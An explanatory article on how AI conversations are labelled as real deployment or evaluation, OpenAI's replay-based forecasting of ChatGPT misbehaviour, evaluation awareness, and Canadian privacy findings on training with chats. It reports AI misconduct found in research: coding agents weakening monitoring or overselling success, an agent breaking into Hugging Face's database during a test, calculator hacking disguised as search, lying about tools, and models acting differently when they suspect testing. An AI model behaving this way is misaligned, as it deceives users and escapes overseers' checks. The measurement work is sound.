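# Where ground-truth labels of real AI deployment come from

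## What a deployment label is and what safety training needs it for

A deployment label marks a recorded AI conversation as coming from real use rather than a test. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT, want to know how their models behave with users and to train out the bad behaviour they find. Both tasks require examples of real use, which need labels because a conversation's text seldom shows where it came from.

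Suppose a model receives this request, with an invoice attached: "This is from one of our suppliers but the bank details have changed since last month, and they want paying by Friday. Does it look right? If so can you write back and confirm?" A bookkeeper at a building firm might have typed it because the bill is due. A developer trying out an invoice-checking product might have typed it too, and attached a made-up invoice. Or it could be an item in a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, written to test whether the model spots a common fraud. The request, the attachment and the model's reply could be identical in all three cases.

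### Transcripts and the two labels on them

A transcript is the full record of one interaction, including the user's messages, the model's replies and any tool calls, such as running a search, opening a file or executing a command. Developers read transcripts to check a model and also use them in training. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains it on example conversations and rewards good replies until it acts like an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that is meant to teach the model, for example, to warn a bookkeeper about changed bank details before anyone confirms a payment.

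Deployment is the use of a model by people or systems that want its output for their own purposes. An evaluation is an interaction that someone sets up to learn how the model behaves. A provenance label records whether a transcript came from deployment or from an evaluation, while a behaviour label records whether the model did something wrong in it. If a bookkeeper uses a model for work, the conversation counts as deployment whether the model catches a fraud or helps commit it.

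Anyone with a transcript and a clear enough definition of "wrong" can assign a behaviour label. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so researchers mostly use a grader, a model with instructions for assigning these labels. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had graders check the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) built graders for the research organisation Transluce that follow a written rubric. For each coding session, the grader records whether the behaviour is present, whether the case was a "tough call", and whether it was severe. The "tough call" flag is useful because behaviour labels are judgements, and graders will get some of them wrong.

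A transcript's provenance is a fact about its history, and it can't be determined from the text of the invoice request. Unless someone who knows where the transcript came from records it, later readers can only guess.

### Channel, purpose and consequences

Even someone who knows a transcript's whole history needs a rule for what counts as deployment. The rule could depend on the channel through which the request reached the model. Requests to a provider's released products make up its production traffic, while benchmark items usually arrive through test software that feeds in prompts and stores the replies. The rule could also depend on the sender's purpose, or on whether a wrong answer would change anything outside the conversation.

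The three often agree, but small changes to the invoice story pull them apart. (An API, in the table, is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.)

| Who sends the invoice request | Channel | What the sender wants | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper with a bill to pay | Released chat app | To know whether to pay | The firm may lose the money |
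| Developer with a made-up invoice | Released product | To see how the model copes | Nothing happens |
| Script that forwards each day's invoices | Provider's API | A yes or no for the payment system | The firm may lose the money |
| Employee of the AI company with a bill from home | Unreleased internal version | To know whether to pay | The employee may lose the money |
| Firm comparing two models on this week's real invoices | Provider's API | To choose a model, and to process the bills | The firm may lose the money |
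| Benchmark designer | Test software | A score | Nothing happens |

The definition of deployment above depends on a request's purpose. The developer's request is therefore an evaluation, although it came through a released product, and the overnight script's request is deployment, although no person typed it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also accept that real requests can be automated. For *EvalDetectBench*, their benchmark of how well models recognise tests, they dropped a question from earlier work because it assumed that real requests always come from a human, and so mislabelled traffic such as an email-sorting system's. The firm comparing two models is a mixed case, and labelling it as either evaluation or deployment loses information.

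Purpose is hard to use in practice because it is in the sender's head. Providers have a record of the channel, so they usually use it as a proxy for purpose. This proxy fails in opposite directions for the developer and the employee. Williams and colleagues exclude employee traffic from the ChatGPT conversations they study, so coming through the product is not enough to put a conversation in their sample.

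The disagreement shows up in data as well as in invented cases. Li and colleagues compiled 20 questions to ask a model about a transcript, four from earlier work and 16 new ones. One asks whether the transcript came from a test suite or a production setting, another whether the motivation was to get a practical task done or to measure performance, and another whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in a concrete way. They tried the questions on transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work tasks, and from a small version of SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the motivation question, it called almost none of these transcripts evaluations (scores of 0.00 to 0.05, where 1 would mean all of them). On the question about origin, the same transcripts scored above 0.89. Most likely, GPT-5.4 answered the motivation question based on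 the purpose written into the task, where somebody wants a spreadsheet or a bug fix, rather than the purpose of the person who sent the task to the model, which was to get a score.

More alarmingly, an interaction can be a test by channel and purpose and still have real consequences. Zhang mentions an internal OpenAI agent that, during an evaluation, broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, expect the boundary between evaluation and deployment to keep blurring. Developers increasingly build evaluations from real work sessions, some tests involve interacting with the outside world, and deployment transcripts could become training data for the next model. A "deployment" or "evaluation" label alone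 therefore doesn't show which criterion was used, and two datasets with the same label may rely on different ones.

### What researchers do with the labels

Much of the demand for provenance labels comes from evaluation awareness, which covers both a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and its tendency to consider the possibility without prompting. Li and colleagues measure only the ability, by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. In a post for OpenAI's blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the situation the model is in. Metagaming is related to the tendency but broader. They confirmed it by hand in about 0.03% of the assistant turns in a sample of production ChatGPT traffic. Because a model may suspect a hidden grader while working for a real user, its suspicions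 are a poor substitute for a provenance label.

The usual measure of the ability is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a classifier scores a random evaluation transcript above a random deployment one:

AUROC = P(score of evaluation transcript > score of deployment transcript), with ties counting half.

Suppose a classifier scores transcripts on how test-like they look, giving two benchmark transcripts 0.9 and 0.4 and two real ones 0.6 and 0.1. The benchmark transcript has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a benchmark and a real transcript, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Li and colleagues chose AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores. Asking a model "is this a test?" may make it more suspicious of everything, but an even rise in suspicion doesn't change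 the order. They accept that the rise may be uneven, in which case some bias remains. They also point out that evaluation awareness has no well-defined ground truth. Calculating AUROC requires only the origin of each transcript as ground truth, and that does have a right answer, at least once someone has fixed the criterion.

Researchers and developers put provenance labels to four main uses:

- To estimate how often a model misbehaves in use, researchers need a pool of transcripts that they know came from use, which they or their graders then mark for behaviour.
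- To check whether tests look real, they mix test transcripts with real ones and see whether a model can tell them apart.
- To choose realistic training prompts, developers need known real requests to draw on or imitate.
- To train detectors of the difference between test and deployment, including probes that read a model's internal activity, they need examples with the right label on each side.

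OpenAI has some evidence that this kind of realism helps. In a 2026 post on the safety of models that work for long stretches, OpenAI argues that an evaluation should match the mix and length of tasks in real deployment. The company turned failures from its own internal deployment into new evaluations, and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is a developer's account of its own system, and several safeguards changed at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still includes fixed tests in the company's approach, alongside monitoring of training and deployment and audits in which people try to provoke failures.

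### Four demands on a source

Those uses suggest what to ask of any supply of transcripts. It should be authentic, representative, correctly labelled and lawfully usable.

An authentic source records real use, in which some person or system needed the output. Conversations with a simulated bookkeeper don't qualify, however lifelike the typing errors. Some sources are partly authentic. In replay, for example, researchers keep a real conversation up to a chosen user message and have another model write the next reply, so the user's side is authentic but the reply is new.

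A source is representative if it resembles the traffic the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and even real traffic may not. Zhang ran the same graders over two sets of real coding sessions. In SWE-chat, a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of it overselling its success. In Transluce's own traffic, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%, from more than 3,600 sessions for each behaviour. A researcher with only one of these sets would get a very different idea of how coding agents behave depending on which one it was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own deployment transcripts, which come from public sources, are unlikely to match any single provider's traffic.

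Correct labelling depends on the records that come with the transcripts. A product log can be full of authentic conversations and still include the developer's made-up invoice, labelled as deployment. Label noise is the share of examples with the wrong label. It can affect both provenance and behaviour labels, and a source with excellent provenance labels may have unreliable behaviour labels if the grader is poor.

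Lawful use depends on consent, on privacy law, and on whether the record still exists when someone wants it. In a June 2026 post about outside evaluators, OpenAI notes that user conversations are private and that labs usually cannot share them with academics or safety organisations. This leaves the most informative evidence with the companies whose models are being examined. The rules also limit what a company can use internally. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats and business accounts. The text was de-identified, meaning that software had removed account links and the personal details it recognised, though a person may still be identifiable from what remains. They acknowledge that their estimates best describe this filtered part of the traffic. Meeting the requirement for lawful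 use made their sample somewhat less representative, which is probably the most common trade-off among real sources.

### Why behaviour under test raises the stakes

Provenance would matter much less if a model behaved the same way in tests and in use. A researcher could then write a varied set of invoice requests, observe the model's behaviour, and worry mainly about whether the mix of requests was right. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whatever the model believes about being tested. Current models do not reliably have this property.

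The best recent evidence comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). It studies agents on long tasks that must decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compares their success rates in safety evaluations with their success rates on production decisions that test a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the evaluations, though many people would have expected them to behave better when tested.

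Such a gap could arise partly because the tests were harder than the real situations. In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or false. The models with the largest gaps were also the ones that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about. A model's idea of what a test is about can therefore change its behaviour, although the experiment does not show that wrong ideas account for the whole gap.

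The effect does not always run in that direction, either. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls very tentative, added one line to a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor's rate changed little, from 57% to 53%. The result covers one added line in one environment, and the author chose that line as the most telling change from an earlier post. Still, it means that nobody can correct a test result by a standard amount in a known direction.

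The remaining option is to compare tests with real use for each model, which is only useful if the four demands are met. If some of the "production" transcripts are really tests, the two groups become more alike and the gap between them looks smaller than it is. If the production sample leans towards easy cases, the gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty. If only the provider may lawfully read the production transcripts, outsiders cannot check the result.

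## OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations

A provider's own logs are the most direct source of deployment transcripts, since the provider knows which product each conversation came through. OpenAI uses its ChatGPT logs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after public release, with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI's post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduces the method, and Williams and colleagues give the technical details. Three of them published a first version on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025.

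The method is replay on a large scale. Nobody has to invent a bookkeeper, because a real one has already typed the question.

### From log to forecast in five steps

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from a released model's traffic, with the same chance for every eligible message. It keeps each message and everything before it, which together make up the prefix, and throws away the rest.
2. The candidate, meaning the model awaiting release, writes the next reply in a set-up that imitates the live product.
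3. OpenAI runs an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on its list.
4. It adds any important finds to the list, freezes the instructions for each grader, and has the graders mark the replies. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on the model's real traffic. It then checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast came.

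This method differs from an ordinary benchmark because its forecasts are checked after release. A forecast of 12 cases per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong, whereas a score of 94% on a fixed set of prompts doesn't predict what will happen with next month's users.

Suppose the bookkeeper pasted the supplier's message into the chat, and the released model advised a phone call to the supplier. Given the same message in the replay, the candidate might advise paying. The log has no record of how the bookkeeper would have responded to that advice, so the replay stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is a little surprising, because some of the behaviours they track, such as encouraging emotional dependence, seem to build up over a long chat. But a prefix can already contain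 many turns, which may be enough.

Each replay is an evaluation in purpose, because OpenAI sends the message to learn how the candidate model behaves, and no user is waiting for the answer. Only the prefix comes from deployment. A careful provenance label would record both facts and name the model that wrote the earlier replies.

### Which conversations are in the sample

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded seven kinds of traffic but did not measure how each exclusion affects the results, so the last column below is inferred from what was left out.

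| Left out | What the sample loses | Likely effect on representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't allow model improvement | Everything these people ask | Unclear, since the sample can't show how they differ |
| Temporary Chats | Conversations that users kept out of their history | Too few sensitive topics |
| Employee traffic | OpenAI staff at work, or trying out the product | Small loss for forecasts about the public, and fewer tests mislabelled as deployment |
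| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work inside large organisations | Too few business tasks |
| API | Requests from other companies' software | No automated requests, such as a script that forwards invoices |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Programming sessions with many tool calls | Too few long tasks in which a model acts by itself |
| Chats with file attachments | Questions about documents, spreadsheets and images | No invoice request, unless the user pastes in the text |

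The attachments are missing because OpenAI's processing pipeline couldn't handle them, so better engineering might restore them. That had not happened by July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes a later simulation that still left out multimodal conversations, which involve more than text.

The study is also restricted to "Thinking" models, the versions that reason at length before answering, and this may matter more than any row of the table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, says the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those settings account for the vast majority of usage. If the balance was similar a few months earlier, the 1.3 million conversations come from a minority of ChatGPT usage.

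The check after release can't reveal any of these gaps, because OpenAI applies the same filters to the traffic it checks against. A forecast that matches the outcome shows only that the method worked on the filtered traffic. The rate of misbehaviour in Temporary Chats remains unknown, and could be higher or lower than in that traffic.

De-identification can also alter conversations in ways that cause labeling errors. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecasts a higher rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but adds that its de-identification software may be causing false positives in that category. This could plausibly happen if the software removes a name or date from the user's message and the model's reply then seems to have invented it. OpenAI suspects that the effect differs between the two models, which would make even a comparison between them unreliable.

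### Who labels the behaviour

The logs supply only the provenance label. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to assign the behaviour labels, with separate instructions for each of the 20 categories. Eleven categories cover content, and nine cover misaligned conduct and related signs.

For the misalignment categories, the grader also reads the candidate's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before replying. Some categories depend on it. For example, OpenAI defines "fabricated facts" as presenting information as true when the chain of thought indicates that it isn't, which a grader couldn't establish from the visible reply. The labels therefore depend on models continuing to reason legibly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, so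 the same graders may miss more of its misbehaviour.

Even an accurate grader can overestimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 good replies. It will flag about 20 replies, half of them wrongly, so the measured rate will be about double the true rate.

Using one grader before and after release hides this problem more than it solves it. If the grader doubles both rates, the forecast can match the outcome even though both are twice the true rate. Two system cards show how much the measured rate can depend on the pipeline. In April 2026 OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies (56 per 100,000) would count as harassment. In July its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was 8.6 per 100,000, yet its simulations found no significant difference in harassment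 between the two models. Most of the drop presumably comes from changes in how OpenAI measures, which it describes as significant. Comparisons made with one pipeline at one time are therefore much more reliable than comparisons of rates from different cards.

### The forecasts against two simpler guesses

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real user messages on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI chose these prompts because they are difficult, so they are far from representative. The other method assumes that the previous model's rate of misbehavior will continue.

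Replay and difficult prompts can be compared on the nine content categories that have difficult-prompt scores. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), each method has 27 predictions of whether a category's real rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Across all 27 cases, replay was correct 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

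Results on difficult prompts can mislead, as they did for help with violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Replay predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3, but the share of unsafe replies on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. GPT-5.1 seems to have improved on what people usually ask while getting worse on the cases OpenAI had collected. Among the large changes, replay was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Results on the difficult prompts were also wrong about this change.

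The gap between 12 and 7 slightly overstates replay's advantage. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concern extremism, where every model scored a perfect zero, so the test could not predict any change. Williams and colleagues count those ties as errors, which is fair if the question is whether the test was useful. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Nine of the 13 cases also come from releases that the team analysed in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, where the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome, replay was right about all four large changes and the difficult prompts about two.

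For the size of each rate, as opposed to its direction, the team registered its hypotheses and its scoring rule in advance. If a grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

A lower score means that the observed count was less surprising under the forecast. For each category, the researchers divided each score by N and subtracted the competing guess's score. They then used a sign-flip test to judge whether the average difference could be due to chance. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign, so the test reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the resulting average favours replay at least as much as the real one did.

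Replay was no more accurate overall than the previous model's rate. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p about 0.66). This result depends on a few common behaviours. Replay did much worse on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 per 100,000 when the previous rate was 268 and the outcome was 322. It did better by almost as much on lying about tools, forecasting 198 when the previous rate was 65 and the outcome was 207. Excluding fabricated facts alone would make replay's average the better one. OpenAI later suspected that its de-identification software had distorted this category, and the GPT-5.6 card describes the category's grader as less precise.

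Replay scored better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs for the nine differences, 24 were at least as favourable as the real result, which gives p of about 0.047. Williams and colleagues decline to call this confirmatory, although it falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found a coding error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and a copying error in one of the previous model's rates. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before the release, and for those the comparison with difficult prompts gave p of 0.13. It gave 0.006 for the April forecasts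 and 0.047 after the corrections.

OpenAI's June post gives most weight to categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, because release decisions should depend on those. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate than the previous rate did in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because using the previous rate assumes no change and so must do badly where rates changed. Nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. Replay can give developers an early warning that a behaviour may have changed, but the previous rate is the better estimate for behaviours that haven't.

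OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means forecasting 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and outcomes also correlate strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), though probably in large part because some behaviours are always common and others always rare.

### A miss by a factor of 21

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. In 700,000 replies, that is about 246 cases instead of about 12. The forecast implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2, compared with about 21 for the actual forecast. Williams and colleagues do not suspect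 an unusual cause for the error.

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay set-up differs from the live product. To separate these, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from GPT-5.4's own traffic. The total error then splits into two ratios:

forecast ÷ outcome = (replay on GPT-5.2 prefixes ÷ replay on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (replay on GPT-5.4 prefixes ÷ outcome)

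In the left-hand ratio, only the prefixes change, while the model and set-up stay the same. In the right-hand ratio, the prefixes come from the same deployment, but the set-up differs from the live product. The errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect replay set-up, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Different prefixes can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that their replays used different sampling software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so it makes sense that an inaccurate copy of the tools would affect it most.

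The choice of prefixes still matters. OpenAI drew them from a long period of each model's deployment, and later found that misbehaviour rates in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. This suggests using only the latest traffic. The comparison is confounded, however, because OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks.

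For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a version of this check into the forecast itself. It replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations, so that a bias affecting both would largely cancel out. It also compared the GPT-5.5 replays with GPT-5.5's real traffic, and found median errors of a factor of 1.2 for content and 1.5 for misalignment. The forecast was for about 40% more disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold (0.1) and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one unchanged category in ten would look changed by chance. It saw no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol, which is reassuring if the repaired set-up can reproduce the behaviour when it exists.

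OpenAI has found it harder to keep up the check after release. In April it published forecasts for GPT-5.5, warning that the pipeline was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases. By July it had changed the pipeline so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promises to make this comparison a priority. The August card for ChatGPT's new default models has no section on replay, but it does report another case where test results differed from results in use. OpenAI found that performance on self-harm worsened significantly in conversations with simulated hostile users, but it found no increase in bad replies when it tried the model online.

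### Whether a model can tell

A replay would be of little use if the candidate model recognised it as a test. To check for this, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from real ChatGPT traffic, replays of that traffic, and traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as real use or an evaluation. Graders also searched the chain of thought for metagaming and for statements about being in an alignment test.

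| Transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
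| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

For a classifier that answers only yes or no, AUROC equals (1 + the share of evaluations it flags − the share of real transcripts it flags) / 2. This gives about 0.97 for each of the traditional tests against real traffic, and 0.499 for replays against real traffic, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

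The traditional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Williams and colleagues mention that the 5.38% of real traffic mistaken for tests largely involves school assignments and users informally testing what the model can do. Judged by the sender's purpose, a user who is testing the model is running an evaluation, so some of these "mistakes" may be correct, and the error would be in the label taken from the log.

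Replays may still be distinguishable from the originals despite the nearly equal percentages, because the classifier judged each transcript by itself rather than picking the replay out of a pair. The comparison also used the easiest case, with GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model and can contain traces that a newer one detects. The finding is also out of date. When OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions for GPT-6 Astra, it found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the model's transcripts, against 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

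### Why one failure in ten million stays out of reach

Replay can only reveal failures that occur on the sampled prefixes. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. A product that handled a billion conversations a week would produce about 100 such failures in that time.

OpenAI puts the practical lower limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample the size of those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would be expected to contain about one case, which is too few to estimate a rate. New kinds of misbehaviour must appear more often to be detected, because OpenAI does not know in advance what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic,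 and on that assumption they could rule out any above a rate of about one in 35,000. So far there is little evidence for the assumption. The main evidence is that the audit, run in retrospect, would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

OpenAI would need to replay and grade 100 million conversations to expect ten cases of the one-in-ten-million failure. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations instead. If a developer includes conversations about weapons at 100 times their natural share, it can divide the number of failures it finds in them by 100 to recover the true rate. This requires knowing roughly which kinds of conversations are risky. It also fails when a new model can do something that no user asked for in the old conversations. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe failures.

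### Measuring with conversations and training on them

When OpenAI replays conversations to measure a candidate model, the model writes replies, a grader marks them, and OpenAI publishes the resulting rate. Unlike training, this doesn't change the model. A model trained on a conversation may retain some of the text and reproduce it in other people's chats.

OpenAI describes using user data for measurement and for training, but in different places. It says that the simulations have exposed blind spots in its older tests and have informed its safety measures and release decisions. Williams and colleagues publish only aggregate figures. The system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 list information that users provide among the sources of training data, and mention filters that reduce personal information. The GPT-6 Astra card refers only to "diverse datasets" and filtering. These descriptions are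 too general to show whether any replayed conversation was also used for training. Williams and colleagues rely on users' permission to use their data for model improvements, which suggests that the same users' chats could be eligible for both uses. If a candidate model had trained on some of the conversations in its own test, the forecast could look better than it should. Williams and colleagues do not report a check for this.

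Some uses fall between testing and training. OpenAI can use its tests built from internal failures to improve a model without training on users' words, but what it learned from deployment still shapes the model. A fixed test becomes less informative as developers keep working to raise the score. Replay is less prone to this problem because OpenAI can draw new prefixes for every release.

Forecasting and training also need different things from the labels. A forecast needs a uniform sample, in which misbehaviour is scarce. At GPT-5.4's measured rates, 700,000 replies include about 2,250 flagged for fabricated facts and only 32 flagged for extremism. A developer training a model to avoid extremist content would want thousands of examples, from any source. Wrong labels also affect the two uses differently. If half of those 32 flags are mistakes, the forecast is twice as high as it should be,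 but the category is still very rare. A developer who trained on the same 32 replies would teach the model to avoid 16 good ones.

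## Canada's findings on consent and the contractors who read chats

OpenAI relies on users' permission when it replays their conversations or trains on them. People with personal accounts give that permission unless they change a setting. In 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began to examine, among other things, whether this kind of permission amounts to consent. The Office published their joint findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

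The findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI has since retired both. The offices did not test later models, but they considered the safeguards that OpenAI says it now uses. OpenAI declined to let them examine its systems, so they relied on its written submissions, interviews with employees and their own tests of ChatGPT as ordinary users.

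### An appropriate purpose without valid consent

Under Canadian privacy law, a company needs an appropriate purpose for using personal information and, in most cases, the person's consent. The four offices found that OpenAI had an appropriate purpose for using chats. They accepted that it needed some real conversations for fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to answer people usefully. OpenAI used only a small subset of chats, removed their links to user accounts, ran another company's filter over them to remove certain identifiers, and told its human reviewers to leave out anything personal. With those measures in place, the offices judged the benefits proportionate to the remaining risk. But they called OpenAI's collection of text scraped from the web overbroad. That text made up over 99% of the data for the earlier training stage, according to the Office of the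 Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

Consent is implied when a company infers it from what people do, such as typing into a chat box after seeing a notice, and express when people say yes to the particular use. Guidelines from the federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices generally call for express consent if the information is sensitive, if people wouldn't reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm.

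OpenAI argued that implied consent was enough because users chose what to type and saw a notice at sign-up that began "Don't share sensitive info" and warned that chats might be reviewed and used for training. The three offices rejected this argument for two reasons.

They found that some of the chats would have been sensitive. The filter removed specified identifiers but left opinions and personal characteristics, which can reveal someone's health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. This information could also be about someone other than the user. For example, a bookkeeper who pastes in a supplier's message also shares the information of the supplier, who never saw a notice.

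They also found that users could not reasonably have expected the practice. When ChatGPT came out, many people probably didn't know that it learned from chats or that human trainers might read them. The notice appeared once, and for people using the website without an account, it appeared only after they sent their first message.

OpenAI told the offices that a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. The offices declined to treat this as approval, since people can't refuse a use they haven't heard of, and opting out through the settings also meant losing their chat history at the time. Their reasoning is persuasive, and it is a problem for anyone who treats "allowed for model improvement" as a record of consent, because for most of these users it recorded only that they had not opted out.

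The consent findings are about training. They don't settle whether OpenAI needs the same consent for replay.

### Quebec's default and the four outcomes

Quebec's office, the Commission d'accès à l'information, applies a law with different rules. When a company collects information directly from someone, its main duty is to explain clearly what it will do with that information. The office first thought that OpenAI had failed in this duty towards all its users. It dropped this objection for account holders and people who had downloaded the app, because OpenAI showed that they had seen a further notice, but kept it for people who used the website without an account.

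Its larger complaint was that ChatGPT had training switched on by default. Since September 2023, section 9.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required technological services offered to the public to set any privacy settings to the most private level by default.

OpenAI argued that users had taken a positive step by clicking "Continue" and accepting its terms. The Quebec office replied that the law gives users a choice about the setting itself, and clicking "Continue" only let them choose whether to use ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued that section 9.1 covers disclosure to outsiders, and that training is an internal use. The government memorandum that introduced the rule gives this argument some support, since it describes privacy settings as "primarily" about sharing data. The office took "primarily" to mean that other settings count as well. It added that training wasn't a purely internal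 use, because a model trained on chats could disclose parts of them to other users.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* attributes the different outcomes to differences between the laws. The table combines the *Backgrounder*'s summary with details from the joint report.

| Office | Training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on chats | Training later models on chats | Overall outcome |
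|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Needed express consent, which OpenAI lacked | Implied consent is acceptable | Well-founded, conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Needed express consent, which OpenAI lacked | No finding | Well-founded, unresolved because of scraped web data |
| Alberta | Needed express consent, which OpenAI lacked | No finding | Well-founded, unresolved because of scraped web data |
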